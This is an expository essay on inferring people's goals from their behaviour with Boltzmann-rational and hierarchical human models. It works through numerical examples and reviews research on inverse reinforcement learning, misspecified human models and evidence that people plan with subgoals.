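# Inferring human goals with hierarchical human models: how rich a hypothesis space can be searched

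## What does it mean to infer a person's goals from what they do?

Goal inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. People do this all the time, mostly without noticing. For example, when a colleague stands up at noon and reaches for a coat, we infer that they are probably going to lunch. In AI research, goal inference is part of value learning, which aims to have an AI system learn what people want instead of giving it a fixed objective. A common technical form is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a lot of a given reward, whereas IRL looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, given some model of how behaviour depends on reward.

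That last condition causes the difficulty. Someone who walks straight past a post office may have nothing to post, may have forgotten the letter in her bag, or may think the office is shut. Her walk looks the same in each case, so an observer can infer what she wants only by assuming something about how goals lead to actions. An AI system can rely on a few such assumptions written by a programmer, which takes little computation, or search through a very large number of candidates, which takes much more.

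### One walker, two goals

A woman leaves her house and comes to a junction. The station is five blocks to the left and a café is five blocks to the right. She is going to one of them, and an observer across the road wants to know which.

Her state is everything about the situation that matters to her next move, which here is just the corner she is standing on. Her actions are to walk one block left or one block right. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action according to how much she wants it. A goal is the simple case in which one outcome carries the reward. Suppose each block she walks has a reward of −1, and arriving where she wants to be has a reward of 7 and ends the walk. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

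To choose well, she has to look beyond the next block. The Q-value of an action, Q(s,a), is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a in state s and makes the best choices after that. If she wants the station, turning left at the junction has a Q-value of 7 − 5 = 2. Turning right takes her one block in the wrong direction, one block back and five blocks to the station, so its Q-value is 7 − 7 = 0. If she wants the café, turning left has a Q-value of 0 and turning right has a Q-value of 2.

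A perfect planner would always take the action with the higher Q-value. Real people dither and take wrong turns, and an observer who assumed perfection would have no way to make sense of a single misstep. The standard repair is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a|s) = exp(β Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s,a′))

The sum runs over all the actions a′ open to her in state s, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter β (beta) sets how reliably she picks the best action. At β = 0 she is equally likely to turn left or right. At β = 1, if she wants to reach the station, she turns left with probability e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88, and right with probability 0.12. At β = 5 she goes the wrong way about once in 22,000 times. Adding the same amount to both Q-values doesn't change the probabilities, so only the gap between them matters.

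Everything so far runs forwards, from a goal to behaviour. Bayes' rule turns it round:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The left side is the posterior, the observer's belief after watching. The right side contains the likelihood, which the Boltzmann rule supplies, and the prior, the observer's belief before watching. Suppose the observer starts with even odds and β is 1. The woman steps left. That step has likelihood 0.88 if she wants the station and 0.12 if she wants the café, so the probability that she wants the station is now 0.88. She takes another step left. Being closer to the station raises both Q-values for that goal by 1, but the gap between them is still 2, so the likelihoods are again 0.88 and 0.12. Multiplying the likelihoods of the two steps gives 0.776 for the station and 0.014 for the café, and the probability that she wants the station rises to 0.98.

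How fast the observer becomes sure depends heavily on β, which the observer can't see and has to assume. At β = 0.1, the first step raises the probability only from 0.50 to 0.55, and it would take twenty such steps to reach 0.98, but the station is only five blocks away. At β = 5, a single step makes the observer nearly certain.

### How closely this matches human judgement

Inverse planning means simulating how an agent would plan for each possible goal and comparing the results with what the agent did. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) asked whether people reason this way about each other. They showed 16 participants short animations of a dot moving through a maze of 17 by 9 squares with three marked goals, A, B and C. They told the participants that the dots were intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal. Whenever an animation paused, the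 participants rated how likely each goal was.

Baker and colleagues compared three models with these ratings. All three used the Boltzmann rule and a small penalty for each move, but they differed in the goals they allowed. The first allowed a single fixed goal, the second let the goal change with some probability after each move, and the third allowed one subgoal on the way to the final goal. They also tested a crude heuristic that used only the latest move and picked whatever goal the dot had just moved towards. In a second experiment, a new group judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point on a completed path. In a third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths by the same alien and predicted which of two new paths it would take from a different starting place. The table gives each model's average correlation with people's answers, cross-validated so that the more flexible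 models had no unfair advantage.

| Goals the model allows | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| One subgoal possible | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The heuristic scores 0.96 in the first column. On most of the animations, looking only at the latest move works about as well as the full calculation, so the case for inverse planning rests on a minority of scenes designed to make the two methods give different answers. In one of these, the maze has a wall with a gap in it. The dot goes round the wall, although the gap would have been the short way to B, and then makes a few moves that would suit A or B equally well. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, evidently because they had taken account of the path the dot could have used and didn't. Unlike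 the heuristic, the inverse planning models reproduce that judgement.

No model did best on every test. In one, people saw the alien pass through the same out-of-the-way square from several starting points, then had to predict a new path. Only the model with subgoals came close to their answers. The model with a changeable goal treated each detour as a change of goal, so it predicted more changes later.

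These are correlations with what observers believed, and the dots had no real goals for observers to be right or wrong about. So the experiments are good evidence that people's judgements resemble inverse planning, at least in small mazes, but they don't test whether inverse planning recovers what a real person wants.

### Two ways to widen the space

A human model here has two parts, a reward function (or goal) and a planner. The planner is the process, with all its limits and biases, that turns the reward function into behaviour. Together they produce a policy, which an observer can compare with what the person did. The hypothesis space is the set of human models that the inference can consider. At the junction, it had two members, one with the station as the goal and one with the café, and both had the same Boltzmann planner at β = 1.

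Baker and colleagues widened the hypothesis space by allowing richer goals. Their fixed-goal model matched people's ratings of the current goal best at β = 0.5, while their model with a changeable goal did best at β = 2, which assumes a more reliable agent. The fixed-goal model could explain a detour only as noise, so it fit best when it assumed a less reliable agent. Richer goals also mean more hypotheses to compare. The fixed-goal model had three in the first experiment, and allowing one optional subgoal on any of the 153 squares raises that to about 460. In the third experiment, the goal and the subgoal could each fall on any of 136 squares, which makes more than 18,000 combinations even with only one subgoal in a nearly empty room.

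The hypothesis space can also grow on the planner side. The smallest step is to change β, and a larger one is to allow for mistaken beliefs. Tan Zhi-Xuan, who posts as xuan and was then a doctoral student at MIT working on value alignment, pointed to a 2018 paper by Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine, *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, as a very small step of this kind. Reddy and his colleagues assume that a person who acts oddly may be acting sensibly given a wrong idea of how her actions affect the world. Their method uses her behaviour to estimate both that wrong idea and her goal. They report that it modelled people's intentions more accurately in simulation and in a study with only 12 users.

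Suppose the observer at the junction gives a prior of 0.10 to the hypothesis that the woman wants the station but thinks it is five blocks to the right, and splits the remaining 0.90 evenly between the two original hypotheses. She turns right. With only the original two hypotheses, the probability that she wants the station would have dropped to 0.12. With the third included, it is 0.26, and most of that comes from the possibility that she is mistaken about where the station is. Further steps to the right don't help the observer tell whether she is mistaken or wants coffee, because she would walk the same way in both cases until she reached the café and, if mistaken, found no station there. A wider hypothesis space protects the observer from a confident mistake, but it also adds hypotheses that the available data can't separate.

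### Two meanings of "hierarchical"

The word "hierarchical" turns up on both sides of this subject with different meanings, and the two are easy to confuse.

A hierarchical planner plans with subgoals or multi-step skills and fills in the details later. Charlie Steiner, who writes independently about value learning, gives shopping as an example in his post *Hierarchical planning* (online by 2 January 2021). A shopper plans to cycle to the supermarket, buy some vegetables and come home, without planning each muscle contraction or a contingency for every shelf the peanut butter might be on. Cycling there then becomes a smaller planning problem, which begins with putting on shoes. Steiner formalizes this as a "context agent", which plans within one simplified picture of the world at a time. The one-subgoal model in the maze experiments is related but much simpler.

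A hierarchical Bayesian model is a statistical model whose priors are themselves learned, and it need not involve planning. Suppose the observer at the junction has watched many morning walkers and found that nine in ten end up at the station. For the next walker, the prior for the station is 0.9, and after a single step towards the café the station is still slightly more likely, at 0.55. Baker and colleagues proposed a hierarchical model of this kind for a different purpose, deciding whether a moving shape is an agent. The upper level chooses between kinds of explanation (an intentional agent, an animal moving without a purpose, or an inanimate object), and the lower level picks a specific explanation of that kind, such as a particular goal.

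A model can combine hierarchical planning with hierarchical Bayesian inference. For example, an observer can learn from many people which subgoals are common, then use that knowledge as a prior when watching another person plan. But neither requires the other, since a flat statistical model can include a hierarchical planner, and a hierarchical Bayesian model can describe people who never plan more than one move ahead.

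### Steiner's question and Zhi-Xuan's reply

In a comment on Steiner's post, Zhi-Xuan wrote that one of the next research projects on the list was to model humans as hierarchical planners and do Bayesian inference over their goals and subgoals. Steiner asked how practical it would be to go further and replace a few hand-crafted goals with a higher-dimensional space of possible human models. He pointed out that such a space needs a loss function or a prior probability to rank the models in it. He also wasn't sure "how many orders of magnitude more computationally expensive it makes everything".

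Zhi-Xuan answered in early 2021 that these were open research questions. Non-parametric Bayesian models have no fixed number of parts and can grow as data arrive. Inference is tractable for certain models of this kind, meaning that the computation needed grows slowly enough to be practical, but not in general. Zhi-Xuan saw grounds for optimism because humans in similar cultures have similar priors over vast spaces of goals and seem to infer one another's goals within those spaces without great effort. Zhi-Xuan expected the problem to get harder, for both humans and machines, when the observer can't assume shared priors about how goals and tasks are structured.

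Steiner also worried that if an environment is complicated enough to make hierarchical planning attractive, full Bayesian reasoning about someone acting in it looks difficult too. This worry gets only one sentence in the thread but seems to deserve more weight. The person takes shortcuts because the complete problem is too big, and the observer has to consider that problem once for every candidate goal. Steiner wondered whether Zhi-Xuan instead had in mind a local search for one probable model under a prior that favours short descriptions, which would take less computation.

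Another comment in the thread under *Hierarchical planning* illustrates how a rich hypothesis space could help. A man wants to win a racing game but loses because he drives badly. A system that models only competent planners will infer that he didn't much care about winning. Given enough varied recordings of his driving, a system with a richer space could learn that he steers badly whatever he is trying to do. It could then look for the simplest goal that, combined with his bad steering, explains how he drives, and that goal would be to win. The commenter conjectured that racing data alone might be enough if they were diverse, but reported no experiment.

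Zhi-Xuan's appeal to human ability is reasonable as an existence proof: some physical system does infer goals from a huge range of possibilities, quickly and from little data. The maze experiments support only part of this claim. In the tasks about current and earlier goals, participants could see every candidate goal, marked with a letter, and had been told that the aliens were heading for those letters. Baker and colleagues wrote that inverse planning requires strong prior knowledge and a search over a potentially very large space of mental states. Their results show that people weigh a few candidates much as Bayes' rule prescribes, but not how people come up with the candidates.

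## Why not use a few hand-written models of human behaviour?

A short list of hand-written human models has several advantages. With five goals and three planners, the observer has fifteen pairs to compare, and a laptop can check them all. Anyone can read the assumptions and argue with them. Because there are few candidates, a few actions are often enough to choose between them. The list's author can also include what psychologists already know about the mistakes people make, which a system starting from scratch would need a lot of data to discover.

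### Temptation at the doughnut shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) shows how well a small hypothesis space can do. It keeps the Boltzmann rule and adds two ways a person can go wrong. She can have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed shop is open, and she can be inconsistent over time because of hyperbolic discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets how impatient she is. If a step is a day and k is 1, she takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

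A naive discounter doesn't foresee this change of mind, while a sophisticated one does and plans around it. Evans and his co-authors illustrate the difference with two walkers in a small grid of streets. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. An identical doughnut shop is closer to her starting point, so neither a preference for doughnuts nor a preference for the café explains her route. Beth, who is sophisticated, reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop.

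The same tastes can produce both walks, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose k is 1 and a doughnut is worth 10 on arrival and −9 one step later, because of regret. The café is worth 7 on arrival. At the start, the café is six steps away and counts for 7/7 = 1. The nearer doughnut shop is three steps away and counts for 10/4 − 9/5 = 0.7, and the shop on the way to the café is four steps away and counts for 10/5 − 9/6 = 0.5. So Alice sets off for the café. Three steps later, the shop on her way is one step away and counts for 10/2 − 9/3 = 2, while the café counts for only 7/4 = 1.75, so she stops for a doughnut. Beth foresees that the short route would end in a doughnut, so she values it at 0.5. The long route to the café takes eight steps and counts for 7/9 = 0.78, which is more than either doughnut shop, so she takes it.

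In this hypothesis space, each human model combines a set of tastes, a set of beliefs, a type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), a value of k and a level of noise. Evans and colleagues gave every value within fixed limits the same prior probability, cut the continuous quantities into a grid and computed the posterior exactly. The core of a discounting planner took about twenty lines of code.

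The inference leaves two main explanations for Alice's walk. Either she acts very randomly, or she is naive and values the café more than a doughnut, but not by enough to resist the doughnut. If Beth's walk passes a closed noodle shop, another possible explanation is that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. In a third example, one person goes out three times, getting a doughnut twice and taking the long route to the café once. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. Without discounting, the same calculation favours the doughnuts and has to treat the long walk as noise.

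Evans and colleagues then asked people to judge the same walks. In one experiment, 120 people who had already seen the walker choose the café rated four explanations. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. In another, 71 people with no such background wrote their own explanations. The three most common kinds of explanation were also the three that the model scored highest, and both the people and the model ranked false beliefs and plain preferences above temptation. Finally, 50 people judged the three outings, and 54% said the walker preferred the café.

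That last figure looks close to the model's 0.59, but its margin of error is 7 points either way, so it doesn't rule out an even split. It does show that people didn't just go with the more frequent choice. Like the maze experiments, this one compares the model only with what observers believe.

### A good fit with the wrong goal

The restaurant model works because the researchers knew which mistakes to include. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans collected cases in which the observer's model of a person leaves something out. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes she knew the opening hours will conclude that she likes walking. If someone keeps forgetting a password and resetting it, an observer with no model of forgetting may conclude that the person wants to reset passwords.

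In their numerical example, a woman has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. The work lowers her utility by 1 unit, and the observer wants to know how much she values having the task done. One model assumes that she plans optimally apart from random noise. Such a planner would do the task on the first day or never, so after six days of delay this model assigns a very high probability to the task being worth less than 1 unit to her. When she finishes it on the ninth day, the model can explain the whole sequence only as noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it began. A second model, which allows for hyperbolic discounting, never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

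Steinhardt and Evans argue that choosing the model that predicts behaviour best isn't enough to avoid these mistakes, because the observer can see only behaviour, not the wants and beliefs behind it. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that wrongly assumes she enjoys boring tasks would still predict her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days.

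Suppose the model with the wrong goal gives a probability of 0.99 to another boring day, every day. Its likelihood for the full record is 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.0037. A rival model has the right goal but a slightly poor planner, which gives a probability of 0.1 to her slacking off on any given day. Its likelihood is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.000027. The record therefore favours the wrong goal by about 140 to 1, because the rival's flawed planner lowers its likelihood by 10% every day, while the model with the wrong goal makes only one bad prediction.

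A model that is closer to the real mechanism behind human behaviour may not predict that behaviour better. Steinhardt and Evans accept that it is reasonable to expect better predictions, since a model with the right goal could predict details such as which chapters someone reads when studying for an exam. But they point out that in language modelling, models that treated text as a plain string of words had long predicted it better than models built on grammatical structure.

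The available data make the problem harder. Internet companies mostly have short records of many people, which make it hard to recover any one person's plan. If a candidate gains two points in the polls, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her and 4% away. Similarly, two people doing different things today may have different plans or be at different stages of the same plan. Even a long record of one person can have systematic gaps. A student's browsing history will show the evenings spent on course notes, but probably not the exam or the internship that followed.

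### What unlimited data can't repair

More data would help with some of these problems. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked which would remain if the observer knew the person's whole policy exactly.

In their framework, the person's real planner is a function g and her real reward function is R\*, so the observer sees the policy g(R\*). The observer assumes a planner f and looks for a reward function R′ that would produce the same policy:

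f(R′) = g(R\*)

If f and g differ, the model is misspecified. The planner f is robust to that error if every R′ that solves the equation is close enough to R\*. In this first paper, "close enough" means either that R′ and R\* have the same optimal policies or, in a stronger version, that they rank all policies in the same order.

A wrong value of β passes even the stronger test. Suppose the woman at the junction has a β of 2, but the observer assumes 1. The observer sees her take the better direction more reliably than expected and infers rewards twice as large as her real ones. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a related model, as long as the rescaled reward stays within the method's size limit.

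At the junction, β mattered a great deal, but only because the observer saw just one or two steps, and with a longer record the observer corrects the mistake.

The stronger guarantee holds only if β is the same everywhere. If the woman is careful at busy junctions and careless at quiet ones, the observer can get the ranking of her policies wrong. The weaker guarantee still holds, because the Boltzmann model recovers the right optimal policies whenever the person has some chance of taking every action and is most likely to take the best ones. A model that assumes perfect planning isn't robust to any error at all.

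Errors about the discount rate are much more serious. Under exponential discounting, a reward t steps away counts for a fraction γᵗ of its value. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer's estimate of γ is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward function may have the wrong optimal policies.

A map with three places shows why. A woman at her office can go home directly or through the park. Her real γ is 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.8. Suppose the first reward function in the table explains her behaviour. The second is the same, except that it adds 80 for reaching the park and subtracts 100 for leaving it. The observer discounts the subtraction to 0.8 × 100 = 80, which exactly cancels the addition.

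| Reward function | Straight home | Office to park | Park to home | Park route at γ = 0.8 | Park route at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Second | 6 | 80 | −90 | 8 | −1 |

The observer can't tell these two reward functions apart, because they predict exactly the same behaviour at 0.8. At the woman's real rate, the first favours the park (9 against 6) and the second favours going straight home (6 against −1). If the observer's γ were closer to hers, a larger pair of payments would have the same effect. Comparing the reward functions at 0.8 doesn't help either, because many different real reward functions would make a woman with a γ of 0.9 behave identically, and these can favour different choices at 0.8.

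Skalse and Abate supposed in their first paper that if the two discount rates (γ) were nearly equal, the inferred reward function would at least be similar to the real one. Their *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that this is not guaranteed. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means they rank all policies the same way, 0.5 means they are roughly unrelated and 1 means their rankings are opposite. If the reward functions are unrestricted, any error in γ, however small, allows a distance of at least 0.5.

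The same holds for errors about how actions change the world. Suppose a woman is walking on ice, where an attempted step to the right takes her straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One reward function gives a reward of 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. The average reward is 1 under both, so she would try to go right equally often. But on firm ground, where every step to the right goes straight, she would want to go right under the first and avoid it under the second. An observer who thinks the ground is firm sees the same behaviour in both cases, so he infers the same reward function, which will be badly wrong in at least one of them.

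Another theorem in the 2024 paper concerns small errors in the observed policy itself. If β is 1, the woman goes left 50.25% of the time when going left is worth 0.01 more than going right, and 49.75% of the time when it is worth 0.01 less. An error of half a percentage point therefore reverses the inferred preference, which is the largest possible mistake under the distance measure. This result seems less worrying than those about γ and the environment, because someone so indifferent loses little if a system sends her the wrong way.

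### Whether small errors stay small

These are all worst-case results, so one bad pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee, even if nobody would ever have those rewards. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study both the worst case and more ordinary ones. Their reward function has parameters, such as the value of reaching a goal. The observer chooses the parameters that make the recorded actions most likely, and the error is the squared distance between these and the true parameters. They measure how wrong the planner is by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they become more different.

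Their worst case applies to any task with continuous actions and any set of recorded actions. They construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the observer's model predicts, except for a quirk that draws her very strongly to the recorded actions if her true reward parameters have certain extreme values. In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and the quirk multiplies the weight on a tiny interval around the recorded action by a billion. The interval can be so narrow that her overall behaviour hardly changes. If the observer doesn't know about the quirk, the squared error of their estimate of her parameters can still be more than half the largest possible.

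Nobody is likely to have a quirk that matches the observer's dataset, as Hong and colleagues say themselves. They go on to prove a more hopeful result, which needs both the real and the assumed policy to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, once an action has become less attractive as a parameter increases, increasing the parameter further can't make it more attractive again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better won't send her back to vanilla. Under this condition, and if the data single out one true set of parameters,

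average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

where c measures how strong the log-concavity is and the divergence is averaged over the states that the person visits. A better model of the person then gives a tighter limit on the error. The condition can fail even in simple navigation problems, and the authors warn that someone who relied on the result when it didn't apply could get a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it.

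They also put upper limits on the divergence that a wrong γ or a wrong model of the environment can cause, and both limits grow in proportion to the error. But the limits can be so loose that they rule out almost nothing. With five actions, rewards no larger than 1 and discount rates of 0.8 and 0.9, the limit for a wrong γ is 50.

The experiments are more encouraging than the formulas. In three small grids, a simulated person could go past lava to reach a goal of unknown value or take a nearer reward of 1. 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. Hong and colleagues made this person either underestimate the randomness or discount the future too heavily. In both cases, the error in the inferred value of the goal grew less than proportionally with the divergence. They found the same in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, for simulated players who misjudged the engine's power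 and for players who were still learning.

They also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer modelled the player as a mixture of near-optimal play and the imitation policy, and its estimate of the landing pad's location improved as the imitation policy's share grew. This evidence is limited because the imitation policy also served as the "true" human, so increasing its share was bound to make the model more accurate. A researcher who adds a new theory of human error can't be sure it will do the same.

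### Which errors justify a larger space

The two groups seem to disagree about how much harm a wrong discount rate does. Skalse and Abate find that even the smallest error can be ruinous, while Hong and colleagues find that the damage grows gradually with the error. Skalse and Abate criticize the other paper's assumptions, particularly its measure of distance between reward functions, because two functions that are close by that measure can still rank policies in opposite orders.

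But much of the difference comes from the reward functions that each paper allows. In the grids, the only unknown was the value of the goal, so no hypothesis could assign a reward of 80 to entering a park and −100 to leaving it. In their first paper, Skalse and Abate note that if the reward function gives a reward for only one transition, a wrong γ does not affect which policies are optimal. A short list of goals therefore protects the observer from some errors about the planner, if the true goal is on the list. So widening the space of goals while keeping one crude planner could make inference worse, because the extra reward functions give the observer more ways to explain the planner's mistakes as strange desires.

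The observer won't necessarily see a poor fit when this happens. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that for any policy that gives every action some probability, there is a reward function that would lead a noisily rational planner to follow exactly that policy. The observer therefore always gets a well-defined reward function, but it may not describe what the person wants.

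An error in β alone doesn't justify a larger space, because the observer can estimate β as one extra number or, with enough data, leave it wrong. But mistaken beliefs, short-sightedness and inconsistent discounting push behaviour in a particular direction, so if the observer ignores them, more data of the same kind will only make it more confident of the wrong answer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested this in randomly generated problems and a driving simulation. Treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational did far more harm than the biases did when the observer knew about them. In one of their grids, a short-sighted person takes a nearby reward because she can't see a better one further off, and the observer concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

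Knowing which biases to include is harder, and recent work has added to the list. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a person who is still learning how to get what she wants, so her early mistakes are weak evidence of her goals. The paper proves guarantees for some inference methods in this setting and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the rewards are already known and learning from it how behaviour relates to reward, so researchers would not have to write the list at all.

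Planning habits belong on the list too. Suppose a woman always walks to the station through the main square, even though a side street would be two blocks shorter, because she plans her way to the square first and works out the rest from there. No single value of β or γ describes this habit, and an observer whose models all assume she plans the whole route at once will probably conclude that she likes the square.

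## How does a hierarchical human model work, and what does it gain?

The woman who walks to the station through the main square may take this longer route because she knows it by heart, even if she doesn't care about the square. On the side streets she would have to choose a direction at every corner, and she would sometimes choose badly. A hierarchical planner can represent this because it chooses among whole skills, such as walking a familiar route, as well as single steps. A "flat" planner chooses only single steps.

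### How a familiar skill can look like a strange desire

The usual formal version of a skill is an option, which has a set of states where it can start, a policy for the steps along the way, and a stopping rule that gives the probability of ending in each state it reaches. The option "walk to the station through the square" starts at the woman's front door, follows twelve blocks of familiar streets and ends at the station. A single step also counts as an option that always ends after one action, so the planner can compare steps and skills on the same scale.

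*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) gives the example of someone who has to cross a city. She chooses between walking and taking a taxi because both have worked for her before. Borrowing a friend's bicycle might be faster, but she may not think of it. An observer who assumes she compared every possible journey could conclude that she likes sitting in taxis.

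The walk to the station shows how large this mistake can be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the side streets take ten blocks and the square takes twelve, and that every block has a reward of −1. Each corner along the way has a wrong turn into a dead end, which adds two blocks, but the first block from her door has no wrong turn. If β is 0.55 and she chooses corner by corner, she goes wrong about one time in five, so each of the other nine blocks on the side streets takes 1.5 blocks of walking on average. That brings the side streets to about 14.5 blocks. The familiar route takes exactly 12, so it is the better choice for someone who makes mistakes at this rate.

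Over ten mornings, the observer sees her walk through the square eight times. He compares two possible explanations. She may only want to reach the station, or she may also enjoy the square enough to walk six extra blocks for it.

In a flat model, she chooses at each corner on both routes, which makes the square route count as 17.5 blocks. This model predicts that she goes by the square on 16% of mornings if she only wants to reach the station, and on 84% if she also enjoys the square. She actually goes that way on eight mornings out of ten, which favours the second goal by about 20,000 to 1. Once the model includes her familiar route as an option, the predictions rise to 81% and 99%. The two mornings on the side streets are then hard to explain if she likes the square that much, so the same ten mornings favour the goal of only reaching the station by more than 90 to 1.

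The observer reaches the right answer here only because he knows which skill she has. Without that knowledge, he would have to guess what skills and subgoals people have.

### Evidence that people break tasks into parts

*Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, by Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), offers a theory of which subgoals people choose. In their example, you leave work to post a letter but don't know the way from work to the post office. You could plan the whole route, or first go to the café where you stop every morning. Going by the café may make the walk longer, but it takes less planning because the way from there is easier to work out.

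In their theory, the value of heading for a subgoal is minus the number of steps in the plan, minus the time it takes to find that plan. A planner picks the sequence of subgoals with the highest total value. Over many trips, it also learns which places are worth keeping as subgoals.

Splitting a search at a subgoal can save a lot of time. On an open street grid, someone who searches evenly in all directions may have to check 221 corners to find a place ten blocks away. With a subgoal halfway there, they would check at most 122 corners across two five-block searches. But the saving depends on how the person searches. As Correa and colleagues point out, someone who plans by imagining a random walk gains nothing from a subgoal, because a random walk often reaches the goal without passing through the subgoal.

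An experiment with 806 people tested the theory on 30 layouts, drawn from all 11,117 ways of connecting eight places into a single network. Each person learned one network by making 60 short trips through it. The screen showed only the connections from the current place, but participants saw the full map every four trips. Afterwards they said which place they would visit on the way from A to B, which they would set as a subgoal, and which they would choose for instant teleportation.

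The theory predicted these answers better than two rival accounts, which derive subgoals from the structure of the environment or from a compact description of good routes. It did best when it assumed that people search all the short routes before longer ones. A simple count of how often each place lies on the shortest routes between other places predicted the answers even better. Correa and colleagues suggest that people use something like this count as an easier substitute for the full calculation, but doubt that anyone works out every shortest route to get it.

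These results rest on what people said about their subgoals, and the instructions had told them that setting subgoals might help. The subgoals they reported were much more weakly linked to the routes they took. When several routes were equally short, people had taken one that passed through the subgoal they later named 75.3% of the time, against 70.5% for a random choice among those routes. The difference is statistically reliable but small, and an observer who infers goals sees only the routes. The researchers think the delay of several minutes between the trips and the questions probably weakened the link.

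Gordon, Chuang and Pezzulo (2026), in *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning*, describe an earlier experiment in which people choosing between two equally long paths through a maze preferred the one that crossed fewer boundaries between clusters of places. In their own study, 34 people looked at a map for 15 seconds before steering a boat through the mapped area in virtual reality. Their eyes first made wide jumps between landmarks, then settled on details near the route they would take. The researchers interpret this as people making a rough plan and filling it in later. However, they had expected a flat search to move from broad to fine too, so the narrowing alone is weak evidence for their interpretation.

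*Behavioral evidence for the hierarchical execution of sequential movements* (Cuevas Rivera and Kiebel, 2026) makes a sharper comparison between flat and hierarchical models, using data from 20 people who moved a fingertip through sequences of large circles on a table. The flat model plans the whole movement at once, so if it turns sharply at one circle, it also turns sharply at the next. The hierarchical model links shorter movements together and can combine a sharp turn with a smooth one. At least 48% of the trajectories showed evidence of hierarchical planning, and the same person often planned one sequence hierarchically and another flat. Together, the two models covered only 69% of the behaviour, and the movements lasted only a few seconds, so the results may not extend to longer activities such as a trip to the shops.

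People may plan in parts because they can't consider many things at once. Ramadan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing*, found that a bottleneck in parallel processing pushes people towards hierarchical strategies. They also trained neural networks on the same task under various limits. Only the networks that combined this bottleneck with a noisy memory and a limited ability to reconsider earlier choices behaved like people.

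There is good evidence that people often use subgoals, but much weaker evidence about which subgoals a particular person uses. People also seem to switch between planning with subgoals and planning step by step, so a human model should allow for both.

### Adding up the possible explanations

Cundy and Filan's method, Bayesian inverse hierarchical reinforcement learning, does allow for both. It gives the person a set of options that includes every single step, and she chooses among the options available in state s by the Boltzmann rule:

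P(o|s) = exp(β Q(s,o)) / Σ exp(β Q(s,o′))

At the junction in the first example, Q(s,a) was calculated as if the woman would make the best choices after her next step. Here, Q(s,o) is calculated as if she will go on making mistakes at the same rate, which is why the ten blocks of side streets counted as 14.5. Once she starts an option, she either follows it perfectly or makes fewer mistakes than when choosing between options.

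The observer sees each step but not the choices behind it. Three steps in a row could be three decisions or one, and nothing marks the point where a skill starts or ends. So the method considers every sequence of options that could have produced the recorded actions and adds up their probabilities:

P(actions | reward) = Σ P(actions | option sequence) × P(option sequence | reward)

The first factor is the probability that the options, once chosen, would produce exactly the recorded steps. It is 1 if they always would and 0 if they never could. The second factor is the probability that someone with this reward function would choose those options in that order. This is the product of the Boltzmann probabilities of the choices.

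Suppose the woman now lives three blocks from the station, β is still 0.55, and there is a dead end at her door and at each of the two corners on the way. She has one skill, "walk to the station", which can start only at her door and always succeeds. From the door, her expected walk is 3 blocks if she uses the skill, about 4 if she takes a single step in the right direction, and about 5.7 if she starts with the dead end. The Boltzmann rule turns these distances into probabilities of 0.554, 0.318 and 0.128. The observer then sees her walk straight to the station.

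| Explanation | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One option | 0.554 × 1 | 0.554 |
| Three single steps | 0.318 × 0.799 × 0.799 | 0.203 |
| Either | 0.554 + 0.203 | 0.757 |

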